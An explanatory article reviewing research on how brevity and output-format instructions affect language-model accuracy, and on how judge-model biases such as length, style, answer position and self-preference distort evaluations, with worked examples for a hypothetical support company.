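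When Anthropic shipped the line with Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026, users were already complaining about Claude Code for other reasons. In March, Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, and later that month it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle. The changes affected different users at different times, which made the complaints look like one broad decline. At first, Anthropic did not reproduce the problems in its own use of the product or in its evaluations.

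The tests before the release had shown no harm from the limits. Anthropic found the 3% drop, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, on one evaluation in the broader set it ran while investigating the complaints.

The scoring method is unknown, so there is no basis for concluding that a judge model's preference for concise answers hid the harm in the first round of tests. Anthropic does report a difference in the tasks, since the broader set included an evaluation on which the line did damage. If the first set contained only tasks that short messages don't hurt, even a perfect judge would have found no harm.

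The support company could easily make the same mistake. Suppose that 10 of its 200 test questions depend on an exception, such as the one for app-store purchases, and that each concise answer to those questions loses 4 points for omitting the exception. The mean falls by only 0.2, which the company may dismiss as noise. If the test set contains no such questions, the mean doesn't fall at all.

The 3% figure is also limited evidence. Anthropic gives no margin of error, and a company that runs enough evaluations will see one of them drop by chance, although chance is less likely to explain a drop for two models. Anthropic also says the line hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. Removing the line measures its effect only alongside the lines that remain, so it might do more or less damage in a different prompt.

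It is also unclear which of the two limits caused the harm. The limit on final responses allowed more detail when a task needed it, but the 25-word limit on text between tool calls had no exception. If the model used that text to plan its next step, the limit could have made its work worse as well as its explanation of the work. Anthropic has since committed to running a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

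### Brevity on questions with known answers

A judge's preferences have much less influence on scores when a task has a known correct answer. Studies of brevity on such tasks have found both losses and gains, and some of the gains are large.

The clearest losses occur on questions with false premises. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on questions in English, French and Spanish, some of them based on satirical articles and misleading forum posts. One question asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party wins the election. No such plan exists, but one answer named Italy and described a secret agreement between the two governments.

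Le Jeune and colleagues compared neutral system prompts with concise ones such as "Answer the question briefly", using several wordings of each. The concise prompts made the models worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%, and the change was statistically significant for 11 of the 17 models. They suggest that a model told to be brief may leave out the explanation it needs to reject a false claim. This can't be the full explanation, because a model can also reject a false claim with a short answer such as "no country does". The instruction may also lead a model to expect that the user wants only a name.

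Phare still has three judge models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) vote on each answer, but they compare it with a correct answer or with a note explaining that the source was satire. Giskard, the company that built the benchmark, says in its post *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* that human reviewers checked the test questions. The researchers also compared a sample of the judges' verdicts with human labels. A preference for length has less influence here than in a general quality score, but it could matter when a short answer rejects the claim only by implication.

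*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports the largest gain. Hakim ran 31 models on 1,485 problems in mathematics, science, reading and common sense, and found 115 on which small models did better than large ones. Seven models then attempted those 115 problems again with a word limit, such as 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension. The four large models improved from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the three small ones fell by about 3 points from 84.4%. The large models' median answer shrank from 197 tokens to 78.

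Hakim's explanation is that large models elaborate too much on easy problems and introduce errors as they go. When the prompt allowed only a final answer, accuracy fell in both groups, so some of the written reasoning was useful. The benefit depended on the task. In reading comprehension, the large models' disadvantage did not shrink (23.5 points to 24.3), perhaps because those questions require combining several sentences of a passage.

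The gain is probably inflated because Hakim chose problems that large models tended to get wrong, and small models right, under the ordinary prompt. Almost any change of prompt should raise the large models' scores on such a set and lower the small models' scores a little, which is the pattern Hakim found. A control prompt with different wording and no word limit would have shown how much of the gain came from brevity. Hakim did not test the word limits on the other 1,370 problems, so the study can't show whether they help overall. Hakim calls the reduction in the gap between large and small models an upper bound, because the large models in the second test were chosen partly for their strong tendency to overthink.

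The harm also depends on how much is cut. *Parameter-Efficient Conciseness Adaptation* (2026) describes training a small model to give shorter answers to medical questions, with an adjustable penalty on length. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the model answered 40.8% correctly after ordinary training, 44.0% with a mild penalty, 31.9% with a medium one and 4.6% with the strongest, which cut most answers to one or two tokens.

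The gain from the mild penalty could be chance, since it is only about one and a half standard errors if the two results are treated as independent samples, but the collapse could not be chance. Average length changed little across the three settings, so a word count alone would not have revealed the damage. The pressure came from training rather than the prompt, so the result is only indirect evidence about instructions like "be concise".

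A judge that rewards length could easily turn a gain of this kind into an apparent loss. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Chiang and Lee that used questions whose answers were already in the prompt. Models still wrote out long calculations and often introduced errors. GPT-4, judging pairs of answers, tended to prefer the long one even when it was wrong and the short one was right. A brevity instruction that fixed those errors would have lowered the models' scores.

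Borisov and colleagues also cite work that found verbose answers are generally less accurate. That correlation is weaker support for brevity instructions, because the same work linked verbosity to uncertainty. If a model writes more when it lacks the information to answer, making it write less won't supply that information.

### Filling in the schema before the reasoning is finished

Research on format instructions has relied more heavily on checkable answers. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, one of the first systematic studies, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked models to solve the same problems in plain text and in JSON or one of two similar notations. They varied the wording of the prompts, had a language model pick out each final answer, and compared it with the correct one. The table gives their results on grade-school mathematics. In the last column, the prompt also included a schema, which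 specifies the fields the answer must contain.

| Model | Plain text | JSON, no schema | JSON with a schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% |

For three of the four models, a plain request for JSON made little difference. Most of the drop in accuracy came from the schema, though not always because it impaired the reasoning. Tam and colleagues report that about 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON answers to these problems failed to parse, so faulty syntax may explain much of its large drop in accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo still lost a third of its accuracy, even though its JSON almost always parsed.

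On another reasoning task, joining the last letters of a list of words, the researchers traced the problem to the order of the output fields. With a setting that forces valid JSON, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field. A language model writes its output in order, so it answered before writing any reasoning. Results on classification tasks were often different. Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better with the JSON setting when choosing among 49 possible diagnoses, perhaps because the format limited it to the permitted options.

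These models are now several generations old. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, repeated the comparison in June 2026 with newer models and a better control. A JSON prompt is usually longer and more demanding than a plain one, so a drop in accuracy may come from the extra demands rather than the format. Fan added a detailed prose prompt that asked for the same analysis as the JSON prompt but let the model write ordinary text. The test used 100 competition mathematics problems, scored by exact match and averaged over three runs.

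| Model | Short prompt, plain text | Detailed prompt, plain text | Detailed prompt, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The format made no difference to Sonnet. Haiku dropped 8 points with the detailed instructions and another 28 with JSON. Without the prose control, the whole 36-point drop would have seemed to come from the format. On easier grade-school problems, JSON changed no model's accuracy by more than 4 points.

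Most of Haiku's loss came from the token cap. Fan had capped answers at 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON answers reached the cap before they were complete. With a cap of 8,192 tokens, Haiku's JSON accuracy rose to 84.0%, less than 5 points below its plain-text result. A developer who saw only the result under the lower cap might drop JSON when a higher cap would have solved most of the problem. GPT-4o-mini never reached the cap, and raising it hardly helped, so its loss must have another cause.

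Fan attributes the loss to the models having to fill in the schema before they had finished reasoning, which the paper calls "premature serialization". To test this, Fan told the models to solve the problem in ordinary text first and then convert the solution to JSON. GPT-4o-mini scored 37.4% when it reasoned and formatted at once, 56.7% when it formatted last, and 59.6% in plain text. Haiku recovered about 80% of its loss by formatting last.

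The errors fit this account. Fan examined 35 problems that Haiku had solved in plain text but failed in JSON, and found that Haiku had left out reasoning steps in 20 of them. The design of the schema also mattered. GPT-4o scored 17.0% when the schema had room only for the answer, and 58.7% when it had one extra field for reasoning.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, reached a partly different conclusion two months earlier. They tested ten models with JSON, XML, markdown and LaTeX (a markup language for typesetting documents). For the six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, 72 of the 76 significant changes in accuracy on reasoning tasks were losses. Three of the four commercial models lost no accuracy on average when the prompt alone imposed the format, and some improved on logic puzzles.

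Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of the models that lost no points in JSON on Lee and colleagues' mathematics problems. It gained about 1 point there but lost 36 in Fan's test. The two results are compatible, because Fan used harder problems, a much longer schema and a tight cap on tokens. When Fan used a light schema, Haiku did as well in JSON as in plain text. The size of the loss from an instruction like "answer in JSON" therefore depends on the combination of model, task and schema.

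Both papers support reasoning first and formatting afterwards, but the evidence on the strongest models is limited. Fan reports that Opus 4.7's score on 133 competition problems fell from 96.2% to 91.0% in JSON, which is not statistically significant on its own. In a later rerun, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% with the heavy schema, far below the original 93%, while its scores in the other conditions remained stable. Fan attributes this drop to changes in the provider's service, but the paper doesn't establish that, so there is some doubt about how well Sonnet performs in JSON.

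### How a judge that likes markdown could hide or invent a loss

Exact scoring revealed these losses because it ignored how the answers looked. A judge with a strong style bias might report something quite different.

Suppose the support company adds an instruction to answer in markdown under fixed headings, which makes 20 of 200 answers worse and leaves the other 180 equally good. The judge always picks the better answer when quality differs. On equally good pairs, it has a style score of +0.7 in favour of markdown, close to what Soumik measured in three judges, so markdown wins 126 more of those 180 pairs than it loses. Subtracting the 20 pairs that markdown loses on quality leaves a lead of 106, or a win rate of 76.5% if a tie counts as half a win. The instruction looks like a clear success to the company, although it made one answer in ten worse and improved none.

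The same judge could also show a false loss. Suppose the ordinary answers use markdown and the company adds "answer in JSON", which doesn't change the content. If the judge prefers markdown to JSON as strongly as it prefers markdown to prose (which Soumik did not test), the JSON answers fall behind by 140 pairs out of 200. Their win rate is 15%, so the company may conclude that JSON has ruined the assistant's reasoning.

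Writing has no correct answer to compare with, so Lee and colleagues checked whether lower scores reflected worse prose or only the judge's reaction to markup. They asked five models to write in LaTeX and had GPT-5.2 score the results. Scores were 4.8 to 15.7 points lower than for free-form writing. When they stripped out the markup and had the judge score the remaining prose, the losses were 4.0 to 16.1 points. If the markup had caused the lower scores, removing it should have restored them. Removing it cut one model's loss by about a quarter, from 13.7 points to 10.1, but two others scored slightly lower without the markup.

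This is good evidence that the LaTeX instruction made the writing itself score lower with that judge, apart from any effect of the markup. It does not rule out length bias, because removing the markup doesn't make a short answer longer. The support company could run a similar check by turning the JSON fields into ordinary sentences and scoring the answers again, as long as it also compares their length with that of the originals.

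Layout can also affect automatic scoring. On one set of mathematics problems, Lee and colleagues first used a program to find each final answer, but it kept missing correct answers that the models had wrapped in markup, which made the format loss look larger than it was. When they replaced the program with a judge model that compared each response with the known answer, the measured loss shrank.

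## What do answer order and self-preference add to the error?

A judge model's verdict can also depend on the order of the answers and on whether an answer resembles the model's own output. Position bias would affect the support company only if it switched to pairwise comparison, but self-preference can also affect its single-answer scores.

### How a favoured slot changes the win rate

Suppose the judge compares the concise answer with the ordinary one on every question. In a share q of the comparisons, the slot decides, and the judge picks whichever answer is in its favoured position. In the rest it decides on merit, and the concise answers win a share w, which is also the win rate they would get from a judge that ignored order. If the company randomises the order, the concise answer is in the favoured slot half the time, so:

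observed win rate = 0.5q + (1 − q)w

With w = 0.40 and q = 0.30, the result is 0.15 + 0.28 = 0.43, so a true loss of 10 points, measured from 50%, looks like a loss of 7. Random order multiplies every difference by (1 − q). This never turns a loss into a gain, but the company would need about twice as many questions to detect the smaller difference with the same confidence.

A fixed order is much worse. Suppose the company's script always puts the ordinary answer first. If the judge favours the first slot, the ordinary answer wins every comparison that the slot decides. The concise answers' win rate is then (1 − q)w = 0.28, so the loss looks like 22 points. If the judge favours the second slot, the win rate is q + (1 − q)w = 0.58, and a harmful instruction looks like an improvement. Adding more questions doesn't reduce this error.

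### What swapping the order repairs

The usual remedy is to judge each pair twice, once in each order. An answer wins if the judge picks it both times, and otherwise the pair counts as a tie. In the example, every comparison in which the judge chooses by slot becomes a tie worth half a win, so the win rate is 0.43 again. Swapping removes the error caused by a fixed order but still shrinks the difference.

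Whether the shrinkage is a mistake depends on the tied pairs. If the ordinary answers are better in 60% of them too, the true win rate is 40% and the ties hide part of the loss. If the tied answers are equally good, 43% is correct, and throwing out the ties would exaggerate the loss. The company can't tell from the verdicts alone which is true, so it should report the share of ties and the win rate both with and without them.

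Estimates of self-preference can depend heavily on how a study counts pairs whose winner changes with answer order. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 verdicts from four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. The judges' preference for their own family was 6.7 percentage points when these pairs counted as ties, but 21.1 points among the pairs with consistent verdicts. Awuni and colleagues don't treat the larger figure as a correction, because keeping only consistent pairs changes the mix of questions and judges.

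A changed verdict may also be random noise. If a judge picks its preferred answer with probability p each time, its two verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which can't exceed 50%. Gemma's verdicts disagreed on 78.8% of pairs, so noise of this kind can't explain its result. A judge that ignored content and picked the first slot 88% of the time would produce about that rate. Qwen's verdicts disagreed on 42.1% of pairs, which could come from either noise or a preference for one slot.

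Graded verdicts preserve some of the information that the tie rule discards. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had judges choose among five verdicts, from +2 for a strong preference for the first slot to −2 for a strong preference for the second. Suppose d is the judge's preference for a given answer, b is its preference for the first slot, and the two preferences are additive. The verdict is then d + b when that answer comes first and −d + b when it comes second, so half the difference between the verdicts gives d and half their sum gives b. If a judge returned +2 with the answer first and +1 with it second, it picked the first slot both times, and the tie rule would record a tie. The calculation instead gives b = 1.5 and d = 0.5, which is a weak preference for the answer.

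A judge can choose the same answer in both orders and still be wrong. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared four judges' choices with the reference answers in JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs. When swapping the order left a judge's choice unchanged, that choice was correct only 60–69% of the time.

### Is position bias still a problem?

Recent results on position bias vary widely. Soumik found position scores of at most 0.04 in five judges. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and found deviations from an even split between the slots ranging from 0.002 to 0.192.

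Soumik measured position bias on pairs of identical answers, a test that can miss it. Gondara and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash called identical answers a tie 95.8% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B did so 99.6% of the time. When the answers differed, both judges leaned towards the second slot by an average of 0.33 on the five-verdict scale. A third judge, Nemotron, leaned towards the first slot by 0.89. In tournaments that always showed four candidates in their listed order, DeepSeek chose the last 44.6% of the time and Nemotron chose the first 67.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if position had no effect.

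Position bias also varies with the material being judged. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest position bias of 0.041 in Norman and colleagues' test on MT-Bench. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons in which the order affected Haiku's verdict. Haiku picked whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, gives a rough idea of a realistic q. When judging overall quality, the judges picked the first slot in both orders in 16.4% of comparisons and the second slot in both orders in 5.4%. These add up to about 22%, not far below the 30% in the example, although some of those verdicts may be noise.

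Position bias probably has more influence when two answers are close in quality, as they often are in an ablation. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes this claim, but its source is a 2024 study by Shi and colleagues. The evidence from newer judges is less direct. Norman and colleagues found that the median share of verdicts that changed with the answer order rose from 0.09 on MT-Bench to 0.17 on JudgeBench, though Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became more stable. JudgeBench is harder, but its answers aren't necessarily closer in quality. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that repeated verdicts from the same judge varied most on near-ties, but it did not swap the order on those pairs, so it can't show how much position contributed.

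As with length bias, the company should estimate q on its own pairs. Swapping the order of the answers won't remove length bias, because the longer answer is still longer in either position. In *PRIMEAPE*, when human annotators called a pair a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

### Measuring self-preference

Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge may prefer its own answer when that answer is in fact better. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues could not determine whether their judges had this bias. They had little data, and rewriting an answer in another model's style would also have changed its quality.

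*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reported that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 favoured their own summaries over those by people and other models. The models also identified their own summaries more often than chance. When the researchers fine-tuned the models to be better or worse at identifying their own summaries, their self-preference changed roughly in proportion.

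Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared judges' choices with human votes. GPT-4's choice matched the human vote 94.5% of the time when people preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred another model's. The difference, 0.52, is GPT-4's self-preference score. Three of the eight judges tested had negative scores, meaning they undervalued their own answers.

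The measure doesn't fully remove the effect of quality. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of these 2,238 pairs, and the remaining 278 may have been unusually close. A judge that was unsure and picked the answer that looked like the stronger model's work would also get a high score.

Awuni and colleagues compared each family's own judge with the other judges on the same answers, and found that Qwen and Yi both had a self-preference of 7.6 points. A simpler comparison, between a judge's support for its own family's answers and its support for other families' answers, gave 16 points for Qwen and no preference for Yi. That comparison is misleading because Qwen's answers were the strongest in the panel and Yi's were the weakest.

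### Familiar text or uncertain judges?

Self-preference may arise because judges give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them. Wataoka and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a high probability to a text, given the prompt. Four of six open models favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than human voters did, whether or not the judge had written the answer. They could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference, but later tests with Llama 2 and Llama 3 models showed a similar pattern.

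Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned about twice the probability per token to answers from their own model family. When they controlled for this predictability in a regression, the estimated family preference fell by 61%. They don't claim that predictability causes 61% of the bias, because something else, such as quality as the judge sees it, could make an answer both more predictable and more highly rated. They measured predictability only on the first 400 characters of each answer.

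Later work attributes much of the apparent bias to other causes. According to Awuni and colleagues, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that some self-preference on tasks with checkable answers reflects answers that are better.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, looked only at cases where the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior. A judge that can't solve a problem may also struggle to recognise the right solution, so it may vote for its own wrong answer by chance. To account for this, they replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question and checked how often the judge voted for it. On AlpacaEval questions, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own inferior answers with an average probability of 39.1%, but only 6.8 points of that remained after they subtracted its support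 for the other models' inferior answers. For Gemma 2 9B, 22.9 of 43.5 points remained. About half of the earlier findings they rechecked were no longer statistically significant.

This is a strong objection to the larger estimates, but it doesn't eliminate self-preference. It also doesn't rule out the familiarity explanation, because another model's wrong answer may be as predictable to the judge as the judge's own. Subtracting the judge's support for that answer would then remove some of the effect of familiarity along with the uncertainty.

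### Could a constraint make an answer less familiar?

In the company's ablation, the same assistant writes both the ordinary and the concise answers. If the judge belongs to the same model family as the assistant and adds 0.5 points to every answer, the bonus cancels out. Self-preference distorts the result only if the instruction changes the bonus. If ordinary answers get 0.5 extra points and concise ones get 0.2, the smaller bonus accounts for 0.3 of the company's 0.7-point loss.

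A plausible reason for such a change is that a brevity or format instruction makes the assistant depart from its usual style, which a judge from the same family should predict easily. If the judge's prompt includes the customer's question but not the instruction, the judge may assign a low probability to a two-sentence reply or a block of JSON and score it lower. Including the instruction could reduce the problem, since perplexity depends on the prompt and a short reply is more predictable after a request for brevity.

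This is an inference from the familiarity explanation, and none of the studies discussed here tests it. The closest evidence is *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which identifies response style as one influence on self-preference. The effect could also be the opposite. JSON's many predictable symbols could lower its average perplexity, and concise answers might be more familiar than long ones to a judge that normally writes briefly.

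The company could test the idea by having judges from the assistant's model family and from other families score both sets of answers. Suppose scores fall by 0.7 with the same-family judge and by 0.3 with an outside judge. The extra 0.4 might be lost self-preference, but the same-family judge might also have a stronger length bias. The company would need to run the padded-answer test on each judge and compare the results before attributing the difference to self-preference.

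### Length and self-preference in medical answers

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured both length and self-preference with eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. All eight answered the 620 questions in Real-POCQi, a dataset of questions that practising US physicians had submitted to a clinical search service. Each model then judged all eight answers to each question, in random order and without the writers' names. It scored them from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and ranked them from best to worst.

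The second dataset, MedSP1000, tested conversations. Each model played the physician in 200 scenarios, with a separate model playing the patient. The researchers cut the full eight-turn conversations to two, four and six turns, and the same eight models judged the physician's side at every length. Including some additional checks, the study collected 13,760 judgments.

Its main measure of self-preference is the average rank the seven other judges gave an answer minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. Every judge ranks the same answer, so a model can't appear biased just because it writes well. In Real-POCQi, judges placed their own answers 1.22 places higher on average than the other judges did. The difference was positive for all eight judges, ranging from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the five criteria barely changed the average on a sample of 100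 questions (1.26 places), and showing the writers' names also made little difference. In the conversations, the average was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, with no clear trend as the conversations grew longer.

Self-preference looked different on other measures. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also put its answers first, so its self-preference was 0.97 places. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. Terra seems to have been a strict marker in general, so its scores alone would make it look biased against itself.

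Ansari and colleagues then estimated how rank, score and self-preference changed when an answer was twice as long. They compared answers to the same question from the same judge's ratings, and adjusted for which model wrote each answer and its position in the order.

| Dataset | Places gained | Rubric points gained | Change in self-preference (places) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-POCQi | 1.31 | 0.59 | −0.54 |
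| MedSP1000, 2 turns | 1.66 | 0.68 | +0.30 |
| MedSP1000, 4 turns | 2.83 | 1.15 | +0.33 |
| MedSP1000, 6 turns | 3.00 | 1.23 | +0.29 |
| MedSP1000, 8 turns | 2.70 | 1.15 | +0.24 |

In Real-POCQi, doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places, slightly more than the average advantage from being judged by one's own model. The researchers didn't pad or shorten the answers, so the longer ones may have been better. A planned review by physicians, which would help settle this, was still incomplete.

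The last column has opposite signs in the two datasets. Judges showed less self-preference on their own models' longer answers in Real-POCQi, but more on longer conversations in MedSP1000. If shortening by instruction had the same effect, the Real-POCQi results would imply that judges give their own models' concise answers a larger bonus, which would hide part of a real loss. The MedSP1000 results would imply a smaller bonus, which would exaggerate the loss, as the familiarity argument predicts.

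The reason for the reversal is unknown. One possibility is that long answers in Real-POCQi already ranked near the top with every judge, leaving little room for self-preference to raise them. The company therefore can't assume that a brevity instruction will change self-preference in a particular direction. These figures also describe natural variation in length, and an answer that is short because there was little to add may be a different kind of answer from one that is short because of an instruction.

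### What judges from several families can fix

Ansari and colleagues recommend using judges from several model families and reporting each judge's results separately. Averaging over a panel dilutes self-preference, so if one of eight judges ranks its own model's answer 1.22 places too high, the panel's average rank for that answer moves by about 0.15 places. Leaving the assistant's model family off the panel should remove most of the remaining effect, but some may persist. Awuni and colleagues cite evidence that judges also favour models that behave like them, whichever company made them.

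The choice of judges can still change the outcome. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel of judges from four model families with panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the two models being compared. The result changed in 18.5% of comparisons. Their judges were older open-weight models, so the figure may differ for current ones. Even so, a company that compares two versions of a prompt should at least use the same panel for both.

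Averaging across judges doesn't remove a bias they share, such as a penalty for shortness, and a larger panel only makes the wrong figure look more precise. Even full agreement among judges is weak evidence that they are right. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a study of twelve judges in which the human voter agreed with their unanimous choices only 60.6% of the time.

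## What does a length-controlled win rate correct, and can it correct too much?

In 2024, Dubois and colleagues added a correction for length bias to the AlpacaEval benchmark. Their length-controlled win rate estimates how often the judge would have preferred the tested answers if they had been the same length as the baseline answers. The estimate comes from a regression on the judge's existing verdicts, so it doesn't require rewriting answers or running the judge again.

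The correction works reasonably well for ranking models, its original purpose. But when answers are written under a brevity instruction, it can remove a real loss in quality along with the length bias.

### The three terms of the regression

The regression adds up three terms and converts the sum into the probability that the judge prefers the tested answer:

P(tested answer wins) = logistic[(θm − θb) + φ · tanh(d / s) + (ψm − ψb) · γx]

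The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−t), turns any number into a probability. A sum of 0 gives 50%, and a negative sum gives less than 50%. Statisticians call the sum the log-odds.

- The model term, θm − θb, is the advantage of the tested model m over the baseline model b once the other two terms are accounted for.
- In the length term, d is the length of the tested answer minus the length of the baseline answer, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. The coefficient φ sets how strongly length affects the verdict.
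- In the instruction term, γx describes how hard question x is for the baseline, and the ψ values allow the two models to respond differently to that difficulty.

Tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, nearly straight around zero and nearly flat beyond ±2. Dubois and colleagues chose it because they expected extra length to have strongly diminishing returns, with the first hundred extra words changing a verdict more than the fifth hundred. Swapping the two answers only reverses the sign of each term, so the win rates of the two models still add up to 100%, and a baseline compared with itself still gets 50%.

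Suppose the support company fits this regression to its concise answers (the numbers are invented). The model term is −0.35, the length coefficient is 1.2, and the instruction term is zero. The concise answers are one standard deviation shorter than the ordinary ones, so the length term is 1.2 × tanh(−1), or −0.91. The terms sum to −1.26, which gives a raw win rate of 22%.

To get the corrected win rate, the company sets the length term to zero. The sum is then −0.35, which gives a win rate of 41%, or 9 points below an even 50% instead of 28. If the answers had been two standard deviations shorter, the raw win rate would have been 18%, only 4 points below the actual raw rate of 22%, because tanh is almost flat by then.

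With real data, the analyst makes this calculation for every question and averages the results. To fit the parameters, the analyst first runs a joint regression over all the models on the leaderboard to estimate the difficulty of each question. A separate regression for each model then estimates its θ, φ and ψ, with those difficulties held fixed. Because each model is fitted separately, adding a new one doesn't change the scores of the old ones.

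Dubois and colleagues had data from more than 120 models on 805 questions. A company that tests one line of one prompt doesn't have data like that, so it would have to drop the instruction term or collect answers from several other models. Without that term, if hard questions tend to get both shorter answers and worse verdicts, the length coefficient can include the effect of difficulty.

### What the correction did to AlpacaEval

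For GPT-4 Turbo, the correction removed most of the effect of asking for concise or verbose answers. It narrowed the range of win rates from 41 points to 10, with corrected rates between 41.9% and 51.6%. Dubois and colleagues measure this sensitivity as "gameability", the spread of a model's win rates across the concise, ordinary and verbose prompts relative to their average. Gameability fell from 26% to 10%.

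The results for the concise prompt alone are less even:

| Model | Raw win rate, ordinary → concise | Corrected win rate, ordinary → concise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0% → 22.9% | 50.0% → 41.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 18.3% → 13.7% | 23.7% → 23.0% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 15.8% → 9.4% | 30.2% → 21.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.7% → 9.2% | 25.3% → 18.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% → 7.4% | 19.3% → 15.8% |
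| Alpaca 7B | 2.6% → 2.0% | 5.9% → 4.5% |

In four of the six models, the concise prompt lowers the win rate by more percentage points after the correction than before. Gameability fell partly because the correction raised the averages it is measured against. But percentage points are a poor unit for win rates near zero. In log-odds, the loss shrank by about a quarter to a third for the older GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, and stayed about the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca. The correction nearly cancelled the effect of the brevity instruction for Mixtral but left a visible loss for the other models, which may be a real loss of content or a length effect that the regression missed.

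The second result concerns agreement with human preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena's leaderboard from 0.94 to 0.98. Dubois and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07 for the difference, so the evidence for an improvement is only suggestive.

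The gain was smaller in a later check. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared AlpacaEval with Chatbot Arena's August 2024 ranking, which included more models. The length correction raised the correlation only from 0.944 to 0.953. With a version of the Arena ranking that also controlled for length, the correlation rose from 0.917 to 0.969. The corrected win rate therefore matches human preferences well when the effect of length is removed from them, but in the August 2024 ranking it matched unadjusted preferences only slightly better than the raw win rate did.

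Leaderboard maintainers may want that. Dubois and colleagues explain that AlpacaEval originally didn't correct for length because people had similar biases, and that models on the leaderboard then exploited the judge's preference further than human readers would probably have allowed. They also say that a benchmark shouldn't depend too much on prompting, since users usually want to know about the model rather than the whole system with its prompt. The support company, by contrast, already knows which model it uses and wants to measure the effect of one line of the prompt, which a metric that barely responds to prompts could hide.

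#### Cutting answers to raise the score

The correction also creates a new way to cheat. A developer can cut every answer to a few characters, except those that are much better than the baseline answer and about as long. The few intact answers are then the only evidence of the model's quality at equal length, and they look excellent. The failures are all very short answers, so an unrestricted regression attributes them to length.

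Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate without safeguards was 25.9%. They then added regularisation, a weak penalty on large values of φ. With it, the regression attributes bad results to the model term first and uses length only for what remains. The corrected rate fell to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. They report that the penalty hardly affected ordinary models.

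They also tested two simpler corrections. The first averages the win rate separately over questions where the tested answer is longer and questions where it is shorter, then combines the two. The truncation trick raised this score by 40.8 points. This correction would also suit a brevity test badly, because concise answers are rarely longer than ordinary ones, so one of the two groups would be almost empty. The second correction divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference. Truncation raised this score by 3.6 points, the smallest gain among the three corrections, but the method was more gameable than the regression (15% against 10%), and its result no longer has a clear meaning as a win rate.

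### People disliked the concise answers even more than the judge did

Hu and colleagues raise the main objection to the correction. They had people compare GPT-4's answers with the AlpacaEval baseline. Besides the concise and detailed prompts, they tested one that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

| Prompt given to GPT-4 | Human win rate | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
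|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The concise prompt's win rate was 39 points below 50% when people judged the answers, 34 points below in the judge model's raw verdicts, and 15 points below after the length correction. A company relying on the corrected figure would have underestimated these readers' dislike of the short answers by more than half.

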